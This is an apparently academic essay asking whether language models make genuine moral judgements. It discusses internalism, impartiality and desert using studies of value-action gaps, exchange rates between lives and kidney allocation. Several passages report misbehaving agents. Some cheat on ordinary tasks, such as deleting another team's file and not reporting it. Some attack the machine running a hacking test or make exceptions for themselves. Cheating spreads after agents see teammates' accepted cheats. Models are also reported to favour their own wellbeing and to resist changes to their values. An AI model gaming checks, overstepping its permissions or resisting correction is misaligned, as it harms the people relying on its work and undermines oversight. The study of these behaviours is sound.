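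A researcher could test for an outweighed motive by varying how much work the model saves by faking a result, and comparing its willingness to fake with its willingness to take a shortcut it considers acceptable, such as reusing old code. Both shortcuts should save the same amount of work and be equally unlikely to be detected. If the model reuses code to save two steps but fakes results only to save two hundred, something makes it less willing to fake. If it takes both shortcuts equally readily, its statement that faking is wrong seems to make no difference to its conduct. An externalist could still hold that the model judges faking to be wrong, but would need other evidence.

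### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared what models say about values with the actions they choose. They paired 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria. They then took 56 values, including honesty, loyalty and social power, from a standard psychological theory. For each value in each scenario, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

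The researchers asked each model how far it agreed with a value, and separately had it choose between the two actions. They used eight wordings for each question, averaged the answers and reduced the average to "agree" or "disagree". With 7,392 combinations of scenario and value, the results were as follows:

| Model | Agreed with the value but chose against it | Disagreed with the value but chose in its favour | Total mismatched |
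|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

Shen and colleagues describe the misalignment as substantial, largely on the basis of a different measure. Their alignment rate is an F1 score, which here works out as

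*F*1 = 2*d* / (2*d* + *m*)

where *d* is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and *m* is the number of mismatches. Cases in which the model accepted the value both times do not enter the formula, although they are the most common. Suppose a model accepts a value both times in 75 cases out of 100, rejects it both times in 10 and gives mismatched answers in 15. It is consistent in 85% of cases, but its score is only 0.57. GPT-4o mini, with 15.5% mismatched, averaged 0.56, the best of the seven.

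The models were also more consistent than chance. A model that accepted three-quarters of the values in each task at random would give mismatched answers about 37% of the time.

Some of the mismatches are not really inconsistent. One model agreed with being loyal and then chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly instead of showing them "unwavering support" every time, as many loyal people would. Other mismatches may come from answering habits. Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's went in one direction, as they would if it usually picked whichever action expressed the value. Selecting a sentence such as "I make decisions for my team" is also closer to filling in another questionnaire than to making decisions for a team.

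### Condemning an act and helping with it

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* comes closer to comparing judgement with conduct. It reports experiments on moral dumbfounding, in which people condemn a taboo act, such as eating a dead pet, but struggle to say what harm it does. GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged such acts much as people do, though a little more leniently. Their verdicts depended on how much they rated the act as bothering them, not on how harmful they rated it. Prinz would expect this pattern from emotional judgements, but the bother ratings are also only text the models wrote, so they don't show that anything bothered the models.

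In a second experiment, GPT-5 acted as an agent and received requests to help with the acts. It consistently condemned them but often helped anyway. It always refused when a control scenario included an explicitly malicious purpose.

The study treats this as a failure to turn moral evaluation into action. But "you ought not to eat your dog" is a judgement about the user, and internalism, as Faraci and McPherson define it, covers only judgements about what one ought to do oneself. A librarian may think a reader's hobby is disgusting and wrong, and still think she ought to find him a book about it. GPT-5 may similarly have judged that adults should decide such things for themselves. Its refusal in the malicious case fits this reading, but GPT-5 may also just have learned to refuse dangerous requests. The experimenters could have found out more by asking GPT-5 whether it would be wrong for GPT-5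 to help.

So a model's willingness to help is as poor a guide to its judgement as blind refusal is.

### Agents that cheat

Better evidence comes from agents that take actions themselves. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

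OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates vary so widely that it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general act on their values.

Gray Swan's figures cover only conduct. A high rate of shortcuts shows a gap between judgement and action only if the model also judges them wrong. A low rate may come from good habits without any judgement, as in Joyce's peaceful community. To interpret the rates in terms of internalism, someone would have to ask the same models whether those shortcuts are wrong.

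The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar with cheating in its hacking tests. For example, a task might allow a model to attack one computer, and the model would attack the machine running the test instead. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked about it afterwards, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often said the rules allowed it, which may have been a sincere misunderstanding.

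A model that sincerely thought its shortcut was allowed did not act against its judgement, so its case poses no problem for internalism. The interesting cases are those in which a model wrote that a step might be cheating and then took it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and carried it out anyway, whereas Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rule but made an exception for itself and treated the action as acceptable.

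GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour looks like weakness of will, or like a judgement that fails to motivate, whereas Claude's looks more like rationalising, in which the judgement itself changes. Internalism is compatible with both, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol's concern made it at least slightly less likely to go ahead. AISI also found cases in which models considered cheating and refrained. If models refrain more often after raising such a concern than in otherwise similar runs without one, that would be evidence that the concern has some influence. However, all of this behaviour may be about obeying the rules of a test, which a model could regard much as Anna regards the dress code.

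Other agents' behavior also strongly affects whether a model cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no teammates' earlier work visible, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not.

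An agent might learn from an accepted cheat that the rules are looser than it thought, which would change its judgement and not just its motivation. That explanation is much weaker for the rejected cheats, since agents saw them labelled as unacceptable.

None of this would disqualify a human being. Psychologists have documented gaps between people's values and their behaviour for decades, for instance over recycling, and people who see a theft often do nothing even though they think it wrong. In a 2014 survey of American professors by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy. The ethicists who ate meat may have been mostly those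 who saw nothing wrong with it, but the much greater disapproval among ethicists apparently made little difference to what they ate.

People who don't act on their moral judgements usually still show them by feeling guilty, making excuses or hiding what they did. When a friend lies after condemning lying, we can draw on years of acquaintance to decide whether she meant it. A model's condemnation of lying is weaker evidence by itself, because models can produce such statements whether or not the statements affect their conduct. So a connection with conduct matters more as evidence for models, even if externalists are right that it isn't part of moral judgement.

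### Moral behaviour as a by-product of reward

A model might behave well, consistently and in line with what it says, only because good behaviour earned the most reward in training. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when the behaviour of an agent trained by reinforcement learning counts as moral. Such an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training favours the policy that collects the most reward.

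Knoks and Slavkovik treat ordinary reward as the agent's self-interest. What is best for an agent can be morally bad, so they argue that morality needs a separate reward function. They count an agent's behaviour as moral if its policy is good or right by the moral function, not merely if it maximises ordinary reward. They apply this test to three earlier systems.

David Abel and colleagues gave an agent a deliberately silly problem in which it doesn't know whether baking people a cake or killing them is ethical. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 points if killing is. The agent may also ask a companion which is ethical. If both possibilities are equally likely, the wrong act earns nothing and asking is free, the agent learns to ask first, because that earns 2 points on average, compared with 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once.

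Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the separate ethical score, which gives "moral" a definite meaning here, but object that the learned policy is moral only incidentally. The agent asks because asking maximises expected reward. This objection is slightly puzzling, since the ethical score is the only reward and they also complain that acting morally is the agent's sole goal. The objection is much clearer for an agent that has something else to gain. They give the example of someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because it makes him look good. He does the right thing, but would stop if donating became unfashionable.

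Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained another system, a Pac-Man player, to avoid eating ghosts, even though eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points. The player learned from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and the resulting reward function mixed ordinary game rewards with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the player's restraint moral, because no part of the reward function represents morality alone.

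Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a system by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward function for each of several values. Unlike a single total, this at least allows for different moral reasons. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you have to save a drowning child, the promise still counted for something, and you may owe your friend an apology. But the system ranks its values in a fixed order, so if welfare ranked above promise-keeping, a promise could never outweigh even a small benefit to someone's welfare. The system also counts the agent's own achievement as an ethical value, which Knoks and Slavkovik think belongs to self-interest.

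Language models trained on human ratings look more like the Pac-Man player, because the ratings don't separate moral values from other preferences. By Knoks and Slavkovik's standard, we would have no principled basis for calling such models' behaviour moral.

That goes too far if the question is what the model has learned. Parents may use the same smile to reward a child for sharing her toys and for finishing her peas, and she can still learn that only the sharing matters to other children. A separate moral score would not guarantee moral judgement either, since an agent could learn to maximise it without grasping what it stood for. Knoks and Slavkovik offer designers a way to say which behaviour they mean by "moral", but it doesn't explain why a trained agent behaves that way.

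Their worry about incidental morality can still be tested by not rewarding good behaviour. Researchers could convince a model that a faked result would get full marks and an honest admission of failure none, in a kind of task where its developer had never penalised faking. If the model had been honest only because honesty was rewarded, it should fake the result. If it admitted failure and explained that someone was going to rely on the result, its honesty would be harder to dismiss as a by-product of reward, especially if it were more willing to fake results that nobody would use.

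## Impartiality between persons

A model that refuses to fake a result because someone will rely on that result is taking another person's interests into account. It might still care more about some people's interests than others'. Many philosophers think moral judgement must be impartial, but they have used the word for two different requirements.

Hare's universalizability requires making the same moral judgment about cases that are alike in all relevant respects. If Anna may break a promise to Ben because her mother is ill, Ben may break a promise to Anna when his mother is ill. Impartiality is a different requirement, which forbids giving anyone's interests extra weight merely because of who they are.

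A judgement can be universalizable without being impartial. Suppose a hospital administrator believes that doctors should treat tall patients before short ones, regardless of how badly each is hurt. His rule names no individuals, he applies it to strangers and relatives alike, and he would accept going to the back of the queue if he were short. He gives the same verdict in every similar case, but he gives less weight to a short patient's pain than to a tall patient's.

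Hare tried to close this gap by arguing that if the administrator accepts the rule for every case, he must accept it for the case in which he is the short patient in agony. Hare thought few people could imagine this fully and still accept the rule, though he admitted in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that a fanatic might. His argument therefore relies on what people want for themselves as well as on treating like cases alike.

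### The descendants of Periboriwa

Joyce doubts that moral judgements have to be universalizable. He describes a tribe that considers it permissible to kill foreigners, meaning anyone "not descended from the blood of Periboriwa". The rule breaks Hare's ban on proper names in moral judgements, but Joyce says we would not hesitate to call the tribe's code moral.

Singer replies that the answer depends on how the elders explain why Periboriwa's descendants are privileged. They might say that people should spare their own blood group, and agree that other tribes may therefore kill them. Or they might say that the descendants are divine, or supremely wise. Either answer would make the judgement universalizable, because the elders would be using the name as shorthand for a general description. But if they feel no need to give any such answer, Singer doubts that their judgement is a moral one.

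Joyce is right about the code as a whole. The elders may think that killing a fellow descendant is wrong whatever the killer wants, that no chief could permit it, and that the killer deserves to suffer. It would be odd to deny that this is a moral judgement just because they can't explain why it covers only their tribe. Many people who condemn murder would explain why killing a person is worse than killing a pig by saying that a person is a person. Singer has argued for decades that this is a bad answer, but their condemnation of murder is still a moral judgement and not merely a preference.

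Singer's doubt is more convincing when applied to the permission to kill foreigners. The elders may have considered foreigners and decided that killing them is acceptable, or it may never have occurred to them that anyone could wrong a foreigner. They have made a judgement about foreigners only in the first case, and asking for their reasons is a good way to find out which case applies.

Singer also has an argument that Joyce can't easily avoid. Joyce denies that chimpanzees make moral judgements, because he thinks a competent speaker of moral language has to know that she is subscribing to a standard. Singer cites a case observed by the primatologist Frans de Waal. A chimpanzee called Puist helped another, Luit, fend off an attacker. When the attacker later turned on Puist, Luit ignored her appeal for help, and afterwards Puist attacked Luit in a fury. Joyce can deny that Puist judged Luit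 by a standard, but Singer points out that judging a particular case by a standard already involves something very like universalizability. An elder who condemned one killing and excused another, while admitting he saw no difference between them, would not be applying a standard.

There is a good case that values count as moral only if they meet a modest form of universalizability, which requires people to give the same verdict in cases between which they see no relevant difference. The case for requiring impartiality is much weaker, at least in the descriptive sense of "moral", in which even the Nazis had a morality.

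Singer's review contains another reason not to require impartiality. He quotes Henry Sidgwick's principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is "of no more importance" than another's. Singer finds it hard to see how evolution could have led people to this principle, since evolution would have made them favour themselves, their relatives and their own group. If he is right, some people arrive at impartiality by reflecting on the morality they grew up with, and requiring it would mean that many of their original judgements did not count as moral.

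### An equal chance of being anyone

In a 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished two sets of preferences that a person can have. Her subjective preferences are her actual ones, which usually favour herself and people close to her. Her ethical preferences are the ones she would have if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected, with that person's circumstances and tastes.

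Harsanyi assumed that a rational person facing uncertainty multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability, adds these up and chooses the option with the highest total. If there are *n* people, her chance of being each of them is 1/*n*, so she will rank an option *x* by its average utility:

*W*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × (*U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + … + *U*ₙ(*x*))

Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe own a building together and can afford either a roof terrace or a lift. Anna lives on the top floor and loves sunbathing, while Chloe uses a wheelchair. Their utilities are as follows:

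| Option | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof terrace | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Lift | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

Anna's subjective preference is for the terrace, by 9 to 5. If she had an equal chance of being any of the three people, she would prefer the lift, by 7 to 4. Chloe prefers the lift either way, so we couldn't tell from her vote for it whether she was thinking of everyone or only of herself.

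Averaging is controversial because it requires comparing different people's utilities on one scale and lets large gains for some outweigh misery for others. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would protect whoever ended up worst off, which in this case also favours the lift.

However, both rules are impartial. If Anna and Chloe swapped utilities, the averages and the lowest scores would stay the same. But a rule that counted Anna's utility four times would choose the terrace before the swap and the lift after it.

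Harsanyi's distinction would count the elders' prohibition on killing one another as only a subjective preference. This makes the distinction too strict if the aim is to classify judgements rather than praise them, but imagining people trading places is a useful way to test whether a model is impartial.

### Swapping the people in a case

A researcher could describe a dispute between two people, ask the model whose side it takes, and then swap their identities while leaving everything else alone. For a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, the model's bias towards Nigerians over Americans would be

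*B* = *P*(tenant | Nigerian tenant, American landlord) − *P*(tenant | American tenant, Nigerian landlord)

where *P* is the share of trials in which the model sides with the tenant. If it does so in 70% of trials when the tenant is Nigerian and 40% when the tenant is American, the bias is 30 percentage points. Any general sympathy for tenants cancels out.

Swapping two names that suggest nothing else about their owners tests universalizability, since nobody thinks such a name is a relevant difference. Swapping nationalities, sexes or incomes tests impartiality. A model could pass the first test and fail the second by consistently favoring one nationality, much as an administrator could treat all tall patients alike while favoring them over short ones.

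Some differences matter even to an impartial judge. A child may have more years to lose than a pensioner, and a poor tenant may need his deposit more than a rich one. The researcher should therefore put Singer's question to the model and ask for the reason behind its answer. If the stated reason for siding with the Nigerian tenant is that he was poorer, the researcher should repeat the case with the American landlord as the poorer of the two. If the answer still favors the Nigerian tenant, poverty was probably not the real reason.

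A model is usually not one of the people in the case. Anna has to imagine not knowing that she lives on the top floor, but a model advising three strangers doesn't need to do this because it has no flat in the building. It could still favour a group, a user, its developer or other AI systems.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most striking evidence of partiality comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who used their fitted utilities to estimate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. For each country *X*, they fitted a curve to the model's utilities for different numbers of lives *N*:

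*U*_X(*N*) = *a*_X ln(*N*) + *b*_X

Here *b* is the utility of a single life, and *a* determines how quickly utility rises with the number of lives. Setting two countries' curves equal gives the exchange rate. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries, and *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and *N* American lives have a utility of ln(*N*), which reaches 2.3 when *N* is about 10.

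Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this rate for GPT-4o. It also valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

These rates depend heavily on the fitted curves. In the example, if *a* were 0.5 for both countries instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would make one Japanese life equal to about 100 American ones. The curves also flatten quickly. With *a* at 1, the second life adds 0.69 to the utility, but the thousandth adds only 0.001. An impartial judge would presumably care about the thousandth person as much as the second. However, the utilities are estimated from how reliably the model chooses, so the flattening may show only that the model barely distinguishes 999 lives from 1,000.

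The wording of the question matters too. Mazeika and colleagues gave the model two observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. They did not say that choosing one group would cause the other to die. A model might prefer the news that someone had survived in a country where medicine is scarce, but be unwilling to let ten Americans die to save that person.

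The rates also change with the writing task. Trhlik and colleagues found that, for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89. Changes of this size are too small to turn a rate of ten to one into equality, but they make it hard to treat any one number as the model's value for a life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged the finding about nationality more directly. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries, two at a time, on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose the middle option every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

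Khan and colleagues infer that the ranking largely results from forcing the model to choose. That is plausible, but it doesn't quite show that GPT-4o is impartial. A model whose developer wanted it to sound fair would also learn to answer "no preference". And even a doctor who sincerely believes that all her patients matter equally is breaking ties unfairly if she always treats the white patient first when two are equally ill.

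Tie-breaking also couldn't explain a rate of ten to one, because a model that used nationality only to break ties would save two Americans over one Japanese person. A researcher could therefore ask a model to choose between saving one Japanese person and saving two Americans, say that whoever it doesn't choose will die, and include "No preference" as an answer. A model that gave each life equal weight would save the two, and would still do so if the nationalities were reversed.

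Results on newer models suggest that the pattern isn't unique to GPT-4o. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, used a similar method to test how models value the lives of people of different races and sexes. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across both. The method probably has similar weaknesses, so the results are better evidence that models rank lives unequally in forced choices than that they would act on those rankings.

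### Whether models favour AI

Mazeika and colleagues also compared how much models value the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in years of healthy life. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. Across models, utilities were moderately higher for outcomes in which AIs similar to the model multiplied. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values.

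It isn't clear what a year of healthy life would mean for a chatbot, so the comparison with an American is hard to interpret. If the model does prefer its own continuation to a stranger's, that would be a serious safety problem, but it wouldn't show that the model makes no moral judgements. Many people would save themselves before a stranger, and most of us don't conclude that they have no morality.

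Some evidence that models favour their own group doesn't show favouritism towards AI. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained praised the group the sentence called "we" and disparaged outsiders, as did some models with further training. But these models learned from sentences written by people, and a model can convincingly continue a nationalist's sentence without belonging to the group that "we" refers to.

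Models seem to favour things that other models have described. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two options that were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. The items included products, scientific papers and films. On average, models chose the option with the AI-written description more often than people did.

The difference was largest for products. In a recalculation from the published data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), all five models chose products described by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. For papers, the models' preference may partly reflect better writing. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a preliminary version of the study, describes the evidence of bias for papers as inconclusive because human raters also preferred GPT-4's abstracts.

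Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, also tested whether models favoured their own writing in particular. The same five models wrote and judged the descriptions, so he could separate a model's preference for its own text from that text's general appeal and from the model's preference for AI prose in general. Models chose their own text about two percentage points more often than these two factors would explain, a difference that could easily be chance. The data make an advantage of more than about four points unlikely. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

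A shared taste for AI prose could still be unfair to people who write their own advertisements. A teacher who gives low marks to essays in a regional dialect can disadvantage pupils from that region even if she doesn't know who wrote them. But she isn't giving their interests less weight because of who they are, and neither is a model that responds only to style.

A researcher can test whether authorship itself matters by keeping the text the same and changing only the author's name. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Chae and colleagues, which found that merely labelling an answer as the judge's own changed the answer's score. That is closer to partiality, though a judge might also treat the label as evidence of quality.

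### What the Moral Machine measures

In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They varied nine factors, including the potential victims' age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, they estimated how much changing that factor alone altered the chance that respondents would spare someone.

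In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Takemoto calculated the same nine effects for each model and measured the distance *D* between these effects and the human averages. *D* was roughly proportional to *S*^(−0.10), where *S* is the model's size, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people. Models that reasoned before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models.

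Takemoto describes this as improving moral judgement, but a model can give answers close to people's without being impartial. People in the original experiment tended to spare fit people rather than unfit ones. Suppose they were 20 percentage points more likely to spare someone fit and 10 points more likely to spare someone of high status. A model that ignored both factors would be √(0.20² + 0.10²), or about 0.22, away from the human averages, so it would look less aligned than a model that copied both biases exactly, whose distance would be zero.

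Larger models' choices may have moved closer to people's by giving more weight to the number of lives, or by adopting people's biases. Either change could reduce the overall distance, so that measure can't show which occurred. Takemoto has published the separate effects, so someone could check whether the effects of sex, status and fitness move towards zero as models grow. An effect of age would be harder to interpret, because favouring the young might reflect the number of years they stand to lose.

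The results may also depend on how the options are labelled. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) examined an earlier study by Takemoto and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's decisions. Takemoto's scenarios also distributed characteristics unevenly between the two labels, so a preference for one label could look like a preference for certain people. With balanced scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several factors. The 2026 study generates its scenarios by Takemoto's method, so a model's apparent bias could still be partly a preference for one label.

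### Friends, family and users

A father who buys shoes for his own son rather than for a stranger's child who needs them more is being partial. Hardly anyone thinks he is doing wrong, and many people would think worse of him if he treated the two children alike. If impartiality required him to treat them alike, most people's moral judgements would fail the test of impartiality.

A defender of impartiality can apply it to rules instead of individual acts. Someone with an equal chance of being any parent or child might well want parents to put their own children first, since children do better when particular adults look after them. The father could accept this rule for every family. The same person would hardly choose a rule that let every tribe kill outsiders, so this defence doesn't extend to Periboriwa's descendants. The rule for parents also has limits. A father may buy his son shoes,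 but he may not steal them from the stranger's child or, if he is a judge, try his son's case.

Bernard Williams objected that this sort of justification can give people "one thought too many". A man who sees his wife and a stranger drowning should save his wife because she is his wife, without also checking that an impartial rule permits it. That seems to describe a loving husband accurately, but a language model's relationship with a user may last only ten minutes, so any partiality it shows to the user needs a different defence.

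A model's role can provide an impartial reason for favoring the person it is helping. Suppose Ben asks a model to help him write to his landlord about getting his deposit back. The model can make his case as strongly as the facts allow without giving equal space to the landlord's. This is partial, but the landlord could use the same model and get equally good help with her reply. Someone who didn't know whether they would be Ben or the landlord could reasonably want both to have such help.

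This defence covers the effort a model makes for its user, but not its judgment about who is right. If Ben caused the damage, the model shouldn't tell him that he didn't and then tell the landlord that he did. *ELEPHANT* reports that some models told both sides of a conflict that they had done nothing wrong, and a user's role cannot justify that kind of partiality. A model also may not help Ben forge a receipt, because the landlord's right not to be cheated doesn't depend on which of them is using the model.

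A researcher could test for permitted partiality by having each side of a dispute ask the model for help in turn. The quality of the help and the model's account of who was at fault should stay the same whoever asks. Swapping users wouldn't reveal every bias. A model that always recommended its developer's products over better ones would fail all its users in the same way. To detect that bias, the researcher would have to swap the names of the companies.

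The defence is weaker when the same model acts for both sides. If Ben and his landlord each have it negotiate the deposit, it can't get the best deal for both of them. It could negotiate separately for each, keeping what each tells it confidential, or act openly as a mediator. But if it quietly conceded more for whichever of them it valued less, the fact that anyone may use the model would not justify it.

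## Desert, blame and guilt

If a human negotiator quietly gave away Ben's deposit to please his landlord, Ben would want the money back, and he would also think the negotiator deserved blame. Joyce includes this idea of desert among the features of moral judgement. A wrongdoer may deserve blame, punishment or a demand for amends. Protevi's *Study questions for Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality* quotes Joyce's description of transgressions as "meriting reparative or punitive response".

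Disliking an act has no such implication. Anna may wish Ben would stop ordering pistachio ice cream, and might even pay him to stop. But if a waiter spilled hot coffee on him, she wouldn't think his order made him any more deserving of the burn.

Thinking that someone deserves a response doesn't commit anyone to giving it. *Desert* (Wu, 2022) treats desert as a kind of fittingness. A joke told at a funeral can merit laughter even though nobody there ought to laugh, and a cheat can merit a partner's anger even if the partner would be wiser to let the matter drop.

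Sometimes nobody is to blame for a wrong act. A three-year-old who bites his sister has done something wrong, but few parents think he deserves to suffer for it. Gibson (2026) therefore distinguishes forming moral beliefs from judging who is to blame for violating a moral norm. Joyce's claim is plausible only if it allows excuses, so that a wrongdoer merits a response unless he was too young to understand, acted under threat or could not have known what would happen.

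### Punishment that does no good

People have many reasons to punish other than desert. A fine may deter other drivers from speeding, and prison keeps a violent man away from the public. Kant tried to remove such reasons by imagining an island whose people have decided to disperse across the world. He thought they should first execute the last murderer in their prison, although there would soon be no society left to protect.

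A milder case supports the same point. A retired doctor, on the last night of his life, tells his nurse that he once poisoned a patient for her money. He has no family, the patient had none either, and the nurse will never repeat what he said. Punishing him couldn't deter, reform or protect anyone. Many people would still feel that he had got away with it, which makes sense only if he deserved a punishment he didn't receive.

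The philosopher James Rachels defended desert partly by its effects. As Wu explains, Rachels thought that treating people according to how they have treated others gives them some control over their own lives. A farmer who helps with his neighbour's harvest can then count on help with his own. This control is a good reason for a society to recognise desert, but it doesn't explain the reaction to the doctor, whose future no longer depends on how others treat him. Wu objects that people often ought to get what they deserve whether or not it has the best results.

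### Guilt comes late

Guilt applies the idea of desert to oneself. Joyce distinguishes it from shame, which concerns a person's shortcomings rather than what she has done. He thinks guilt is at the core of conscience, which makes people keep to their standards even when nobody else would punish a breach.

Stich doesn't see how guilt could do this. People typically feel guilty after they have done something wrong, so guilt can't easily explain why someone returns a lost wallet instead of keeping it. Perhaps she expects to feel guilty if she keeps it and wants to avoid that. Stich says this doesn't match his own experience of returning wallets, or his students' experience, except when students from religious families are thinking about sex. Even if people did reason this way, a belief about guilt would be moving them, not guilt itself.

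Guilt could still affect compliance over a longer period. A girl who feels dreadful after betraying a friend's secret may become less inclined to betray the next one without predicting how she would feel, much as a child who has burnt her hand becomes wary of stoves. Guilt would then have helped form her conscience, though it wouldn't be her motive for keeping the next secret. Joyce's account needs an explanation like this, and Stich's objection is convincing against the simpler one.

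Stich prefers the model of how people learn their culture's rules that he developed with Chandra Sripada, which gives guilt no special role. In this model, people who have stored a rule are intrinsically motivated to follow it and to punish anyone who doesn't, that is, even if they expect no benefit. Sripada and Stich think emotions help motivate punishment, but they are less persuaded by the evidence that emotions also help motivate compliance.

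An intrinsic motive to punish would produce much of the behaviour we would expect from a belief in desert. Someone with this motive might want to punish the dying doctor even though it would do no good. But wanting to punish someone is different from thinking that he deserves it. A driver may want to shout at the cyclist who has just overtaken him while knowing that she did nothing wrong.

The model also includes a second route to moral judgement, explicit reasoning, which may bypass both the stored rules and the emotions. Stich points out that judgements reached this way would come without the intrinsic motives to comply and punish. An internalist might deny that they are moral judgements. If they are, a language model could make moral judgements by reasoning alone and have no inclination to punish anyone.

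### A morality without desert

Many people who make moral judgements reject desert. Wu, who defends desert, describes scepticism about it as the dominant view among philosophers today. Suppose Clara, a prison governor, is a consequentialist and so judges acts by their results. She thinks all suffering is bad, including a murderer's, and that punishment is justified only when it prevents something worse. She sees no point in punishing the doctor. She also thinks torture is wrong regardless of what the torturer wants or his government allows, and she has risked her career to stop it. Her view of torture is clearly a moral judgement and not merely a strong preference.

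Joyce could reply that Clara keeps a thinner notion of blameworthiness. She doesn't think the torturer ought to suffer, but she may well think he is at fault, that his victims are right to resent him and that he owes them an apology. *The Evolutionary Roots of Moral Responsibility* (Fischborn, 2023) describes judging someone responsible as believing that certain responses to that person, including expressions of blame as well as punishment, can be justified. Wu argues that some people can be more deserving than others even if nobody deserves to suffer.

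This reply works for Clara, but a stricter consequentialist will judge blaming by its results, like any other act. For him, "the torturer is to blame" can only mean that blaming the torturer would help. That leaves very little of the ordinary notion of blame, since blaming an innocent person sometimes helps too. His judgement that torture is wrong still seems to be a moral one, but only because it meets other criteria, such as inescapability and independence from authorities.

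So a model shouldn't fail the test for refusing to recommend pointless punishment. A more revealing question is whether the model thinks a torturer, unlike a guest who comes to dinner without a tie, has something to answer for.

### Who gets the kidney

Researchers have studied how models assign blame but have rarely considered desert. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests judgements of responsibility and blame separately, because an excuse can reduce someone's blame without removing their responsibility for what happened.

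Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked whether such judgements affect what people get. They gave 12 models a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged his health, for example by drinking heavily or smoking. They tested some of the models both with and without reasoning, making 19 configurations in all. The models held the patient who had damaged his health almost exactly as responsible for his behaviour as people in an earlier study had, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale against 4.42.

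The models usually did not act on this judgement. About 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, but models did so only 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most of the time, they chose to allocate the kidney at random. Models also rated deciding on the basis of the patient's behaviour as more unfair (5.6 on a seven-point scale) than people did (3.9). When models rated the patient with the harmful habit as highly responsible but still chose random allocation, their written reasoning usually acknowledged his responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

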